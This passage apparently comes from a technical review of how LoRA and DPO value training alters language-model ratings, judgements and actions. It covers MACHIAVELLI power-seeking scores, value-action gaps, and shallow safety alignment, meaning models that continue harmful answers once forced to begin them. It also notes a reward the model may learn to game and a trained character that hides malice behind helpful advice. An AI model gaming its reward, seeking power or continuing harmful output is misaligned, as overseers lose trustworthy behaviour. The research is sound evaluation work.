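The MACHIAVELLI text games come closer to testing actions. On each turn, the model reads a scene and a list of possible actions, then replies with the number of its choice. The only goals given in the prompt are achievements and points. Annotations of the scenes then provide scores for power-seeking, disutility (harm to the well-being of others) and moral violations.

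One profile in the first version was meant to reduce power-seeking. In the table, 100 is again the score of an agent that acts at random, and lower scores are better.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 128.3 → 102.2 | 94.3 → 96.6 | 93.9 → 94.2 |
| Disutility | 193.5 → 102.0 | 96.4 → 97.5 | 94.7 → 96.4 |
| Moral violations | 97.3 → 97.4 | 88.5 → 92.8 | 86.5 → 85.0 |

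After survey training, Qwen's power-seeking fell by a fifth and its disutility by nearly half. But Qwen started far above the random agent, and training brought it down to roughly where the other two models already were. Those two models barely changed or got worse, so Qwen's improvement is weaker evidence that survey training can change actions than it first appears.

The details weaken the Qwen result further. The benchmark divides power into money, physical power, social power and utility. Qwen's scores rose slightly on the first three, so the whole fall came from utility, which dropped from 184.8 to 103.6. Disutility followed almost the same pattern. It stayed at about 190, close to its starting level, under two other profiles, and averaged 141 under the profile designed to reduce it, with a standard deviation of 27 across five runs. Scores that sit near either 190 or 100 suggest that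 a few games, or even a single repeated choice, may account for most of the fall. Scores for each game would show whether they do.

In the revised version, Nie and colleagues lowered one value at a time and reported changes from the control model. Lowering the value placed on power left Qwen's power-seeking unchanged, raised Llama's by 5.5 points and reduced Falcon's by 1.7. They point out that the survey describes power mostly as legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, while the games count power-seeking and its harmful side effects.

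Lowering achievement worked better. Game scores fell by 7.3 points in Qwen, 3.1 in Llama and 9.6 in Falcon, as expected if the lowered value affected play. However, scores would also fall if the models had become worse at the game. Lowering power gives a rough idea of how much scores change for reasons unrelated to achievement. It reduced them by 2.2 points in Llama and 5.2 in Falcon but raised them by 6.6 in Qwen, so only Qwen shows a large effect specific to achievement. In the first version, scores typically varied by 4 to 9 points between runs of the same model, so the smaller differences could be chance.

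The Reddit verdicts are moderately good evidence that survey training changes judgements, at least when it lowers a value. The evidence from games is weak, especially for the values that matter most to safety.

### When models choose differently from what they profess

A model's ratings and actions may differ even before fine-tuning, so a developer needs to measure the gap in the untuned model before attributing a gap in the tuned one to the adapter. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

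*Mind the Value-Action Gap* measured how well models' stated values match the actions they choose, across 56 Schwartz values, 12 countries and 11 topics. For each combination, GPT-4o-mini and other models first stated whether they agreed with the value, then chose between two described actions, one that expressed it and one that went against it. The paper reports poor agreement between the two answers, with scores such as 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

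Those are F1 scores for the "disagree" answers, so they need careful reading. F1 combines the share of "disagree" actions that matched a stated "disagree" with the share of stated "disagree" answers that led to such an action. The models agreed with 70% to 80% of the values, but F1 ignores cases where the statement and the action were both "agree". Counting all cases, the statement and the action conflicted in only 14% to 19%. If a model disagreed with a random quarter of the values in each task, its statements and actions would conflict in 37.5% of cases.

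Some of the remaining conflicts may also come from the test items themselves. Annotators accepted 88% of a sample of generated actions as correct, so about one in eight may not have expressed the intended value. In one example, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which many loyal people would also do. The problem is clearer for GPT-3.5-turbo, which rejected the value in words but favoured it in its choice of action in 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts.

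*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a gap in the other direction. Across 24 models, altruistic choices averaged 66%, and the models overestimated their own altruism by 12 percentage points. The size of such gaps also depends on how researchers elicit the preferences, which is the subject of *Mind the Gap* (2026). *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own personality poorly predicted consistent behaviour. Researchers should test the same model with more than one wording before and after training, because changing the prompt can create or remove a gap without any change in the weights.

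A model choosing between two described actions still doesn't have to carry out its choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models perform the tasks they chose. Some choices were between a short and a long version of the same task, and the models picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. In another part of the study, the models had free time and access to a command line and web search. The study didn't measure promise-keeping, but its design could easily be adapted to do so by requiring a model that says it will keep a promise to do the work involved.

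### Values trained with DPO

There seem to be few tests of DPO-trained values in tool use or long tasks. The closest studies test what models write or how they choose in short scenarios.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train rank-4 LoRA adapters on 15 values, such as honesty, empathy and privacy, in eight open models with 8 to 13 billion weights. They then had the models write essays, raps and other texts on 212 political topics, and used an extraction model to list the values in each text. The target values appeared more often after training, so the adapters changed open-ended writing about subjects that the training data had not singled out.

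The same extraction model had selected the training pairs, so the result is partly circular. If that model mislabels a certain tone as honesty, training will reinforce the tone and the test will count it as honesty. People who checked the training examples found the intended value in 84% of the honesty examples but only 38% of the empathy examples. Arora and colleagues suggest that readers notice empathy only when an answer goes beyond what they expect of any chatbot. Using a second extraction model or human readers would make the writing test more convincing.

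Liu and colleagues first used SFT to train four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on data from which they had removed examples relevant to the values under study. They then used DPO to train a separate version of each model on each of 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, with 4,000 preference pairs per value. They tested the models' choices in 11,188 value-conflict scenarios, and a judge model scored how well each action fitted a given value.

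They report the change as a share of the room available. If $a$ is the average score for a value before training and $a'$ the score after it, then

$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half of the remaining gap, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25. $G$ makes it easier to compare values that start at different levels, which would have helped with the high starting ratings in the survey experiments.

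Liu and colleagues' training consistently moved the models' choices towards the target value. This is more encouraging than Nie and colleagues' DPO result. The difference may be due to the data, since Liu and colleagues trained on written answers that differed clearly in the target value rather than on survey material.

Their results also show that it is hard to predict which other values will be affected by training on one. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect that training on one had on the other. Comparing the model's internal activations as it applied the two values raised the correlation to 0.45, which is useful but leaves much unexplained. A developer therefore can't assume that an adapter for promise-keeping will also make a model more honest just because the two ideas seem close. The scenarios are also single episodes, so they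 don't show whether a model keeps to a value over many steps of work towards another goal.

### A three-step test

Someone with an adapter trained to favour keeping promises can run a small version of the whole sequence. The test needs the original model, the trained one and a control. For DPO, a suitable control is a model trained on the same pairs with the preferred answer in each chosen at random, so the text and format are the same but the preferences reflect no consistent value.

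**Rating.** Each model rates 40 new statements about promises and 40 about other values, scoring each statement ten times on a scale from 1 to 6. Half of the statements about promises should use wording unlike the training data. The ratings for promises should rise compared with the control, and the others should stay roughly the same. If the original model already rates promises at 5.5, this step can show a drop but hardly any improvement.

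**Judgement.** Each model then gives a verdict on 200 dilemmas about broken or burdensome promises, labelled by people who know the written rule. Taking the promise seriously should lead to blame in half of the dilemmas and approval in the other half, so an adapter that only makes the model harsher will improve on the first half and get worse on the second. The developer should report how many verdicts changed as well as the average shift in probability.

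The last step tests the model's actions by giving it a task with tools and a reason to break a promise. For example, the model manages bookings for a community hall and promises Ana the room for Friday evening. Several messages later, another group offers to pay more for the same evening, and the model has been instructed to favour higher income. The booking record shows whether Ana still has the room, regardless of what the model writes about keeping promises.

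Each task needs a second version in which Ana only asks about the room and the model promises nothing. Suppose the trained model keeps the room for her in 70% of tasks with a promise and 50% without one, and the control does so in 55% and 48%. The promise raises the rate by 20 points for the trained model and 7 for the control, so the effect of training is 13 points. A third version, in which keeping the promise would cause serious harm because the hall is needed as a flood shelter that evening, tests whether the model has learned to keep every promise.

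With 200 independent tasks in each version, the margin of error on those 13 points is about 14 points, so the result could be due to chance. Halving the margin would take about 800 tasks per version.

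## Checking whether the change is shallow

An adapter can pass tests of rating, judgement and action and still have only a shallow effect. Researchers use "shallow" for four problems. Training may change only the opening words of an answer. It may leave the old behaviour in the network and bypass it. Its effect may fade after further training on something else. Or it may change which side the model takes but not the reasons it gives. A model can have one of these problems without the others, so each needs its own test.

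### Only the opening words change

An answer's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the DPO loss depends only on that sum. In the worked example, training lowered the log-likelihood of the promise-breaking answer by 18. If that answer has 40 tokens, the loss is the same whether each token's log-probability fell by 0.45 or the first token's fell by 18 and the other 39 stayed the same. In the second case, the model almost never begins by recommending the concert, but once an answer has begun that way, the model continues it as it would have before training.

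Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found something close to the second case in chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. On 330 such requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers also made the base version of the model, which has no safety training, begin its answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model could therefore appear safe after learning little more than to start its answers with a refusal.

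To see whether chat models had done this, they compared each one with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When an answer had already begun in a harmful direction, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it in up to 57% of cases.

Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training data. People who write examples for SFT don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

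A change concentrated in the first few words of an answer isn't necessarily a fault. Those words often determine the answer's position, as in "I'd help your friend move", and even the model before fine-tuning would usually continue in the same direction. But the model doesn't recover when an answer starts badly.

DPO should be less prone to this than RLHF, because each rejected answer takes the model through a complete bad answer. The loss lowers the probability of every token in it, given the bad tokens before. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the effect in three models with 8 to 9 billion weights, using versions without built-in safeguards. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters with DPO on safety pairs, and computed how much training had suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers:

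$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With standard DPO, suppression averaged 3.3 between positions 20 and 100, making a typical token about 27 times less likely, so the change extended well beyond the opening words. Yet the trained models still continued an unsafe answer that had already begun in 34% to 60% of cases, compared with 82% to 89% before training. Suppressing the words of one stored answer doesn't prevent the model from writing a different unsafe answer.

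Kumar and colleagues then changed the order of the training data. They ranked the pairs by how much closer the untrained model's answer was to the safe answer than to the unsafe one, and trained from easy to hard in three stages. At the start of each stage, the current model became the reference model. Average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose to 9.0, and the models continued 15% to 29% of the unsafe answers. On three safety benchmarks outside the training data, harmful answers fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9%.

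Part of the extra depth may come from renewing the reference, which resets every implicit reward to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting the weights begin to affect them again. All the runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so it is unclear whether standard DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would reach the same depth. But renewing the reference can't fully explain the safety gains. A version with new references but random order within each stage reduced harmful answers by only about 4 points, while one with gradual ordering and a fixed reference reduced them by 9.7.

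A more direct remedy for shallow alignment is to train the model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 safety examples and mixed them with ordinary instructions. In half of the safety examples the refusal came at once, and in the rest it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it 4.5% of the time after this training, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

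The model may also still represent the problem internally while it continues a bad answer. The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts an answer partway through, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reads the model's hidden vectors at that marker. These vectors separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers got longer. The vectors at the latest words of the answer gave a much weaker signal.

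For promise-keeping, the simplest test is to ask for three considerations on each side before the recommendation. If the adapter has changed only how answers begin, its effect should shrink. A second test starts the answer with "I'd go to the concert" and lets the model continue. With a dangerous request, the best continuation would be an abrupt reversal, but here the model can also give weight to the promise by adding "But first ask whether your friend can manage without you." The developer should therefore compare the trained model with the control model rather than expect every answer to change sides.

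### The old behaviour is still in the network

Research on the second problem looks inside the model. A feed-forward layer turns a token's representation $z$ into a sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FF}(z) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot z)$$

Each term is a neuron. Its vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate it, the function $\phi$ turns the match into an activation $m_i$, and $v_i$ makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

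In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this description to study toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden vectors to recognize toxic text, then found the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

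DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons activated less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that many small changes across the layers had shifted the representation $z$ away from the region that triggers these neurons. DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and the researchers could restore the toxic output by reactivating the neurons.

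Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect comes from quieting toxic neurons. They took GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B before DPO and set the activations of each model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma, so quieter toxic neurons explain only part of the drop in toxicity.

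The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, for a net reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups and copied the activations of all four into the models as they were before DPO. This reproduced more than DPO's full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral, about 94% of it in Gemma and 85% in Llama. The result confirms that the effect is widely spread, though such high figures are not very surprising, because the four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell.

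The two teams locate the change in different places, but both treat their findings as a sign of fragility. Lee and colleagues point to a few toxic neurons that could still activate. Yang and colleagues argue that because the change is spread so thinly, harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked", and a small disturbance anywhere might bring them back. But a widely spread change could also be sturdier, since no single neuron matters much, so the location of a change doesn't by itself show how easily it can be undone.

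A low-rank adapter's small size doesn't show that the change is shallow either, because small changes to many weights can add up to a large effect. Suppose an output is the sum of 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. Raising every weight by 0.001 raises the output by about 4.1, while changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.06. Training pushes the weights toward changes that add up. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that lowers toxicity, they matched or beat DPO in all four models, although the models became slightly worse at continuing ordinary text.

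A change is shallow if the model returns to its old advice when nobody has asked for it. Being able to recover the old behaviour is a poor test, because switching off an unmerged LoRA adapter restores the old model exactly, so every LoRA adapter would count as shallow. That test makes little sense for many values either. A model that gives good advice about promises has to understand why people break them, and it should still be able to write a story about someone who does.

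An easy but rough test of whether the change is shallow is to run the LoRA adapter at slightly reduced strength. Suppose the original model recommends keeping the promise in 50% of its answers, and the trained model does so in 90%. If reducing the adapter to 90% strength only lowers the figure to 86%, the behaviour can withstand some disturbance. If the figure drops to 60%, training has only just pushed the model past the point where its answers change. Paraphrased questions and unfamiliar settings are more important tests because they resemble what users will do.

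### The effect does not last

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a general reason to expect alignment to fade. It treats a language model as a text compressor. Text with probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well can compress it well. According to the paper, when further training disturbs a model, how well it compresses each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Alignment uses far less text than pretraining, so the model's fit to the alignment data suffers most, and the model tends to drift back towards its pretraining. The paper calls this elasticity.

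In the paper's experiments, elasticity was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. However, the theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers did not follow models through all of pretraining and alignment. They also leave for future work how much further training it takes before elasticity appears, which is what a developer would most want to know.

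Even further training on harmless data can make a model give more harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on database queries raised it to 15.4%, and training on school mathematics to 3.3%. After the same three kinds of training, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate was at most 2.9%, compared with 1.8% before. How long the effect of alignment training lasts therefore depends heavily on the model and the later data.

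Llama's loss of safety was closely tied to the opening words of its answers. The researchers repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. Harmful answers then stayed at or below 3.2% on all three tasks. The model learned to summarize and write queries almost as well as it had without the penalty, but scored about four points lower in mathematics.

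When a developer teaches a model one value after another, the second may displace the first. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by taking two objectives from each of four datasets, training them in both orders and saving the adapter after each stage. The table shows the share of held-out pairs on which the relative preference for the better answer had grown (50% means no change). The last column is the gain that remained after stage 2 divided by the gain after stage 1.

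| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 67% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 34% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 44% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 101% |
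| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 43% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 108% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 105% |

In the first three datasets, the objective with the higher accuracy after stage 1 also kept more of its gain. UltraFeedback is an easy case because its two objectives overlap. Training on instruction following alone had already produced 84.3% on honesty, so the second stage largely repeated the same training and is weak evidence that gains last.

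Training order also affected the final result. On HH-RLHF, training harmlessness first left the model with 61.4% on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness. The reverse order scored lower on both, at 59.7% and 55.4%. PKU-SafeRLHF showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The study used only one random seed, so it gives developers a reason to try both orders but doesn't establish which value to teach first.

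Some of the forgetting did not show up in averages. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average implicit-reward margin for helpfulness almost doubled during harmlessness training, from 0.62 to 1.23, even though accuracy fell by ten points. This can happen when a minority of pairs have very wide margins. The researchers therefore also tracked individual pairs, using the difference in average log-likelihood per token. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin grew on only 39.3% of pairs. The quarter of pairs with the widest margins after stage 1 lost the most, and the quarter with the narrowest lost nothing on average.

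Some of that loss may be regression to the mean, since pairs picked for unusually wide margins tend to fall back toward the average. But on UltraFeedback the pairs with the widest margins gained the most, so forgetting has no fixed pattern. The developer of a promise adapter would therefore need to test it on the same questions before and after later training, because the clearest cases, which the developer may take for granted, could be the ones that weaken.

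Bhandari and colleagues also looked for the cause. If the second objective directly opposed the first, their gradients would have a cosine similarity near −1. The measured values ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, which shows little sign of direct opposition. The researchers suggest indirect causes, such as drift or no longer training on the earlier data.

Their comparison of saved adapters is weaker evidence. They joined all the numbers in $A$ and $B$ into one long vector and found that stage 2 moved it almost at right angles to its position after stage 1. But $A$ starts with random numbers. In the library they used, the default settings give each $A$ matrix a squared length of about $r/3$. With rank 32 and 224 adapted matrices, the total length before any training is about

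$$\sqrt{224 \times \frac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9$$

The reported lengths after stage 1 range from 48.8 to 49.4, so the stage 1 vector consists almost entirely of its random starting numbers. A right angle to those numbers is weak evidence about whether stage 2 undid what stage 1 had learned. Comparing the products $BA$, which start at zero, would avoid this problem. The researchers treat the adapter comparison only as supporting evidence.

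To test durability, a developer can train the promise model further on data it is likely to meet later, such as a thousand customer-service answers. The starting model should receive the same training, because customer-service data may change advice about promises by itself. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the original and promise-trained models' scores, and $s_0'$ and $s_1'$ are their scores after the extra training, the share of the gain that lasts is

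$$R = \frac{s_1' - s_0'}{s_1 - s_0}$$

If the scores are 50% and 90% before the extra training and 54% and 78% after it, $R$ is 24/40, or 60%. A developer who will never train the model again doesn't need this test, because an adapter doesn't degrade with use.

### The reasons do not support the stance

A model can support the intended position with a reason unrelated to the target value. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *V-RoLoRA*, describe this as a common weakness of SFT. They trained models to write short opinions that express chosen values, such as Schwartz's. In their example, the target value is security and the question is whether to subsidize student loans. The model trained only with SFT generates an opinion supporting subsidies on the grounds that women and minorities no longer need loans to prove themselves to employers. That is a reason against the policy, and it has no clear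 connection to security. After further training, the model's stated reason is instead that lower debts make the economy more stable.

This is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how often such mismatches occur. The example shows that they can happen, but not that SFT often causes them.

The system in the paper has several LoRA adapters, called experts, and a small router that mixes them according to the values requested. If $v$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the target values, the change to a weight matrix is

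$$\Delta W(v) = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_m g_m(v)\,B_m A_m$$

where the router sets the weights $g_m(v)$. After SFT, Wang and colleagues train the experts and router with GRPO. A small classifier reads each answer and predicts which values it expresses, and the reward is the share of values on which the prediction $\hat v$ matches the target:

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[v_k = \hat v_k]$$

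This reward measures reasons only indirectly. With ten possible values and two targets, an answer that expresses no value still scores 0.8, because it correctly omits the other eight. A classifier that detects the value of security may also count any mention of stability, even in an argument that supports the wrong side.

The same classifier scored the final results, so the model may have learned to get high scores from the classifier instead of expressing the values. The classifier was also less reliable on rare combinations of values. In all four settings, GRPO improved the score that pools all decisions, but in three of them it lowered the score that gives each value equal weight.

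Human judges provide a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. Three annotators with a background in psychology or related fields compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the full system to ordinary LoRA with the values in the prompt by 65% to 27%. The most informative comparison is with a baseline called MOELoRA, which appears to be the full system without GRPO, since the two have identical automatic scores. The annotators preferred the full system to MOELoRA by 38% to 30%, with 32% ties. The paper gives two different sample sizes, so the margin of error on that 8-point lead is either about 11 points or about 8. The reward may have improved the answers, but the human evidence for this is thin. In addition, the annotators judged overall fit to the values, not whether the reasons supported the stance.

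DPO could leave the same gap, because it gives one label to the whole answer, covering both the recommendation and the reason. In the concert pair, a model could learn to prefer "I'd help your friend move" without changing its reasons. Tests should therefore score the recommendation and the reason separately. For example, 90 of 100 answers might recommend keeping the promise, but only 63 of those 90 (70%) might support it by mentioning that the friend is relying on it or that the user gave their word. The other 27 might say instead that concerts are loud and expensive.

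A model can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so even a fitting reason may not have influenced its recommendation. The developer can test this by changing the facts. If the model's stated reason is that the friend has planned the day around the promised help, the developer can add that the friend has found someone else and doesn't mind. If the advice depends on that reason, it should become less firm. If it stays just as firm, the model may have learned to repeat a recommendation whenever the word "promise" appears.

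### Whether LoRA or DPO is to blame

None of these problems seems specific to LoRA or DPO. Qi and colleagues found changes concentrated in the opening words of answers from chat models trained by other methods, while Kumar and colleagues found that LoRA with DPO changed probabilities deep into an answer. If the elasticity theory is right, it applies to any alignment method that uses far less data than pretraining. The mismatched reason about student loans came from a model trained with SFT.

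The internal studies of toxicity examined only DPO, so they can't show whether other methods leave as much of the old behaviour in place. Yang and colleagues expect similar patterns after SFT and RLHF but did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks mostly added a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, which suggests the pattern is more general.

Both techniques carry some risks. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues merged one adapter after another into a small model. DPO can make even preferred answers less likely. But no study here trains the same model on the same value data with and without LoRA, and with and without DPO, and then runs all four kinds of test. So for now, a failed test is better evidence about a particular adapter and its data than about either technique.

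### A test for each symptom

| Symptom | Test | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours the promise only when the recommendation comes first | Ask for considerations before the decision, and have the model continue answers that start on the other side | The value affects more than the opening words |
| The old advice returns after a slight change in wording or in the adapter's strength | Paraphrase the questions, use unfamiliar settings, and run the adapter at 90% strength | The new behaviour has room for ordinary disturbance, even if the old one is still in the network |
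| The gain fades after training on other data or another value | Give the starting and trained models the same further training, then compare them on the same questions | The gain survives that kind and amount of training |
| The recommendation is right but the reason is irrelevant or supports the other side | Score reasons separately, then change the fact that the reason relies on | The advice responds to the considerations behind the value |

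## Making the gain carry further without unwanted side effects

Someone who trains a model on promises to friends may hope that its advice about lenders and customers changes too, while its arithmetic, honesty and opinion of concerts stay the same. Wanted and unwanted changes beyond the training examples both come through the same weights, so a method that extends the wanted changes can also extend the unwanted ones. Each method therefore needs tests for both.

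### Preference pairs from a written character

AI companies use "character training" to shape an assistant's manner and apparent values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published an open version that combines DPO, LoRA and a later SFT stage. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on 11 characters in turn. Most of the characters are styles, such as sarcastic or poetic. Three are closer to values: one puts the flourishing of humanity first, one loves all living beings, and one hides malice behind helpful advice.

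Each character has a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. For promise-keeping, one statement might be "I keep my word to people, even when a better offer comes along."

To get the preferred answers for DPO, the researchers gave the constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and told it to answer in character. The rejected answers came from the model in training, which answered the same prompts without the constitution. Some prompts came from LIMA, a general instruction dataset. For the rest, the researchers wrote several prompts for each statement in the constitution and had Llama 3.3 70B extend the list. They then ran DPO with a rank-64 adapter and $\beta = 0.1$, and added a small SFT term and a KL penalty.

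This procedure needs no labellers, but the two answers in a pair differ in which model wrote them as well as in character. The researchers could partly control for this because they trained 11 characters, and a model that had only copied the larger model's general style would fail a test that distinguishes between them. A developer training a single value can't run that test, which is another reason to have the same model write both answers.

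### Adding the model's own descriptions of itself

After DPO, the model generated more training data. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about its own character, such as a request for a long biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained a second rank-64 adapter on these 12,000 texts with SFT and merged it with the first. They hoped the texts would supply details of the character that the constitution had left out.

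They compared the result with two methods that leave the weights unchanged: a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and activation steering. Each model answered 500 prompts with an added instruction to drop any role-play, and a classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer. System prompts often failed this test. Steering did well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the fully trained models did best on average.

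In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes. The last column shows how often a judge model rated the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of the model trained only on pairs.

| Model | F1, preference pairs only | F1, pairs and self-descriptions | Coherence win rate |
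|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

This is a rare direct comparison between training on preference pairs alone and training on pairs followed by another kind of text. The second stage clearly helped, but it also added training, so more pairs might have produced some of the same gain. The researchers leave varying the amount and source of the texts to later work.

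The classifier also measures how an answer sounds. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama all refused, each in its own voice, and Maiya and colleagues describe their training as changing manner more than content. Their results show that a trained voice can persist under pressure. A promise adapter would need the same tests, scored by counting recommendations instead of using the classifier.

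Another of their tests comes closer to measuring choices. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had chosen, had GLM 4.5 Air infer the choice from the answer, and ranked about 150 traits from 25,000 such answers. Training raised the traits in the constitution and lowered their opposites, which the constitution hadn't mentioned, so the change had spread beyond the written statements. Training on the loving character also made the three models more alike, raising the average rank correlation between their trait preferences from 0.44 to 0.87. However, GLM 4.5 Air had also written the preferred answers used in training.

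### How the data needed grows with the number of values

A developer may want to teach several values at once. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, derived how many examples DPO needs as the number of values grows. They count an error when, in a new pair, the implicit reward for the preferred response is no higher than the one for the rejected response.

The proof uses a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer and each answer is a single token. Each value has two clusters of prompts, such as statements a cautious person would accept and statements they would reject. For value $k$, the hidden vectors in these clusters are centred on $b + c_k$ and $b - c_k$. All prompts share $b$, and the directions $c_k$ of different values are at right angles. New prompts come from the same clusters, so the theory covers only in-domain tests.

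With $K$ values and $Q$ examples in each cluster, the bound on the error rate is

$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

To bring this below 5%, $Q$ must be about 760 for one value, 880 for ten and 1,000 for a hundred. This growth is logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in the number of values adding about 120 to $Q$. The total still rises quickly, from about 1,500 examples to 17,600 and 199,000, because every value needs its own examples.

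These counts are a poor guide to how many examples real training needs. The bound holds only with a certain probability, and for ten values, Im and Li's formula for the minimum probability in their main theorem is negative unless each cluster has at least 160,000 examples. The prompts in a cluster must also be nearly identical. With 880 examples and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers, they can typically differ from the centre by only about 7% of the length of $c_k$, and real questions about promises vary far more.

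The experiments support the general trend. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements written for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, such as "risk-averse", updating either the last layer or all the weights. Margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly with more personas. When all the weights were trained, test error rose almost linearly with the number of personas in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. But every run had the same number of training steps, so each persona received less training when there were more of them. Longer training might close part of the gap. Im and Li did not test LoRA or out-of-domain performance.

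### What the theory suggests about spread

Im and Li's equation for the margins is useful beyond the bound, because it shows how one training pair affects another prompt. If $r_j$ is the margin of pair $j$, then

$$\dot r_j = \frac{\beta^2}{\tau N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, s_{ij}\,\langle g(x_i), g(x_j)\rangle$$

Here $\dot r_j$ is the speed at which the margin grows, $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate, $N$ is the number of training pairs, and $g(x)$ is the hidden vector of prompt $x$. The weight $w_i = \sigma(-r_i)$ shrinks as the model learns pair $i$. The factor $s_{ij}$ compares the answers in the two pairs. It is 2 if both prefer the same token over the same alternative, −2 if they have opposite labels, and 0 if they share no tokens. A training pair therefore changes the margin on a new pair to the extent that the two pairs share answers and their prompts have similar hidden vectors.

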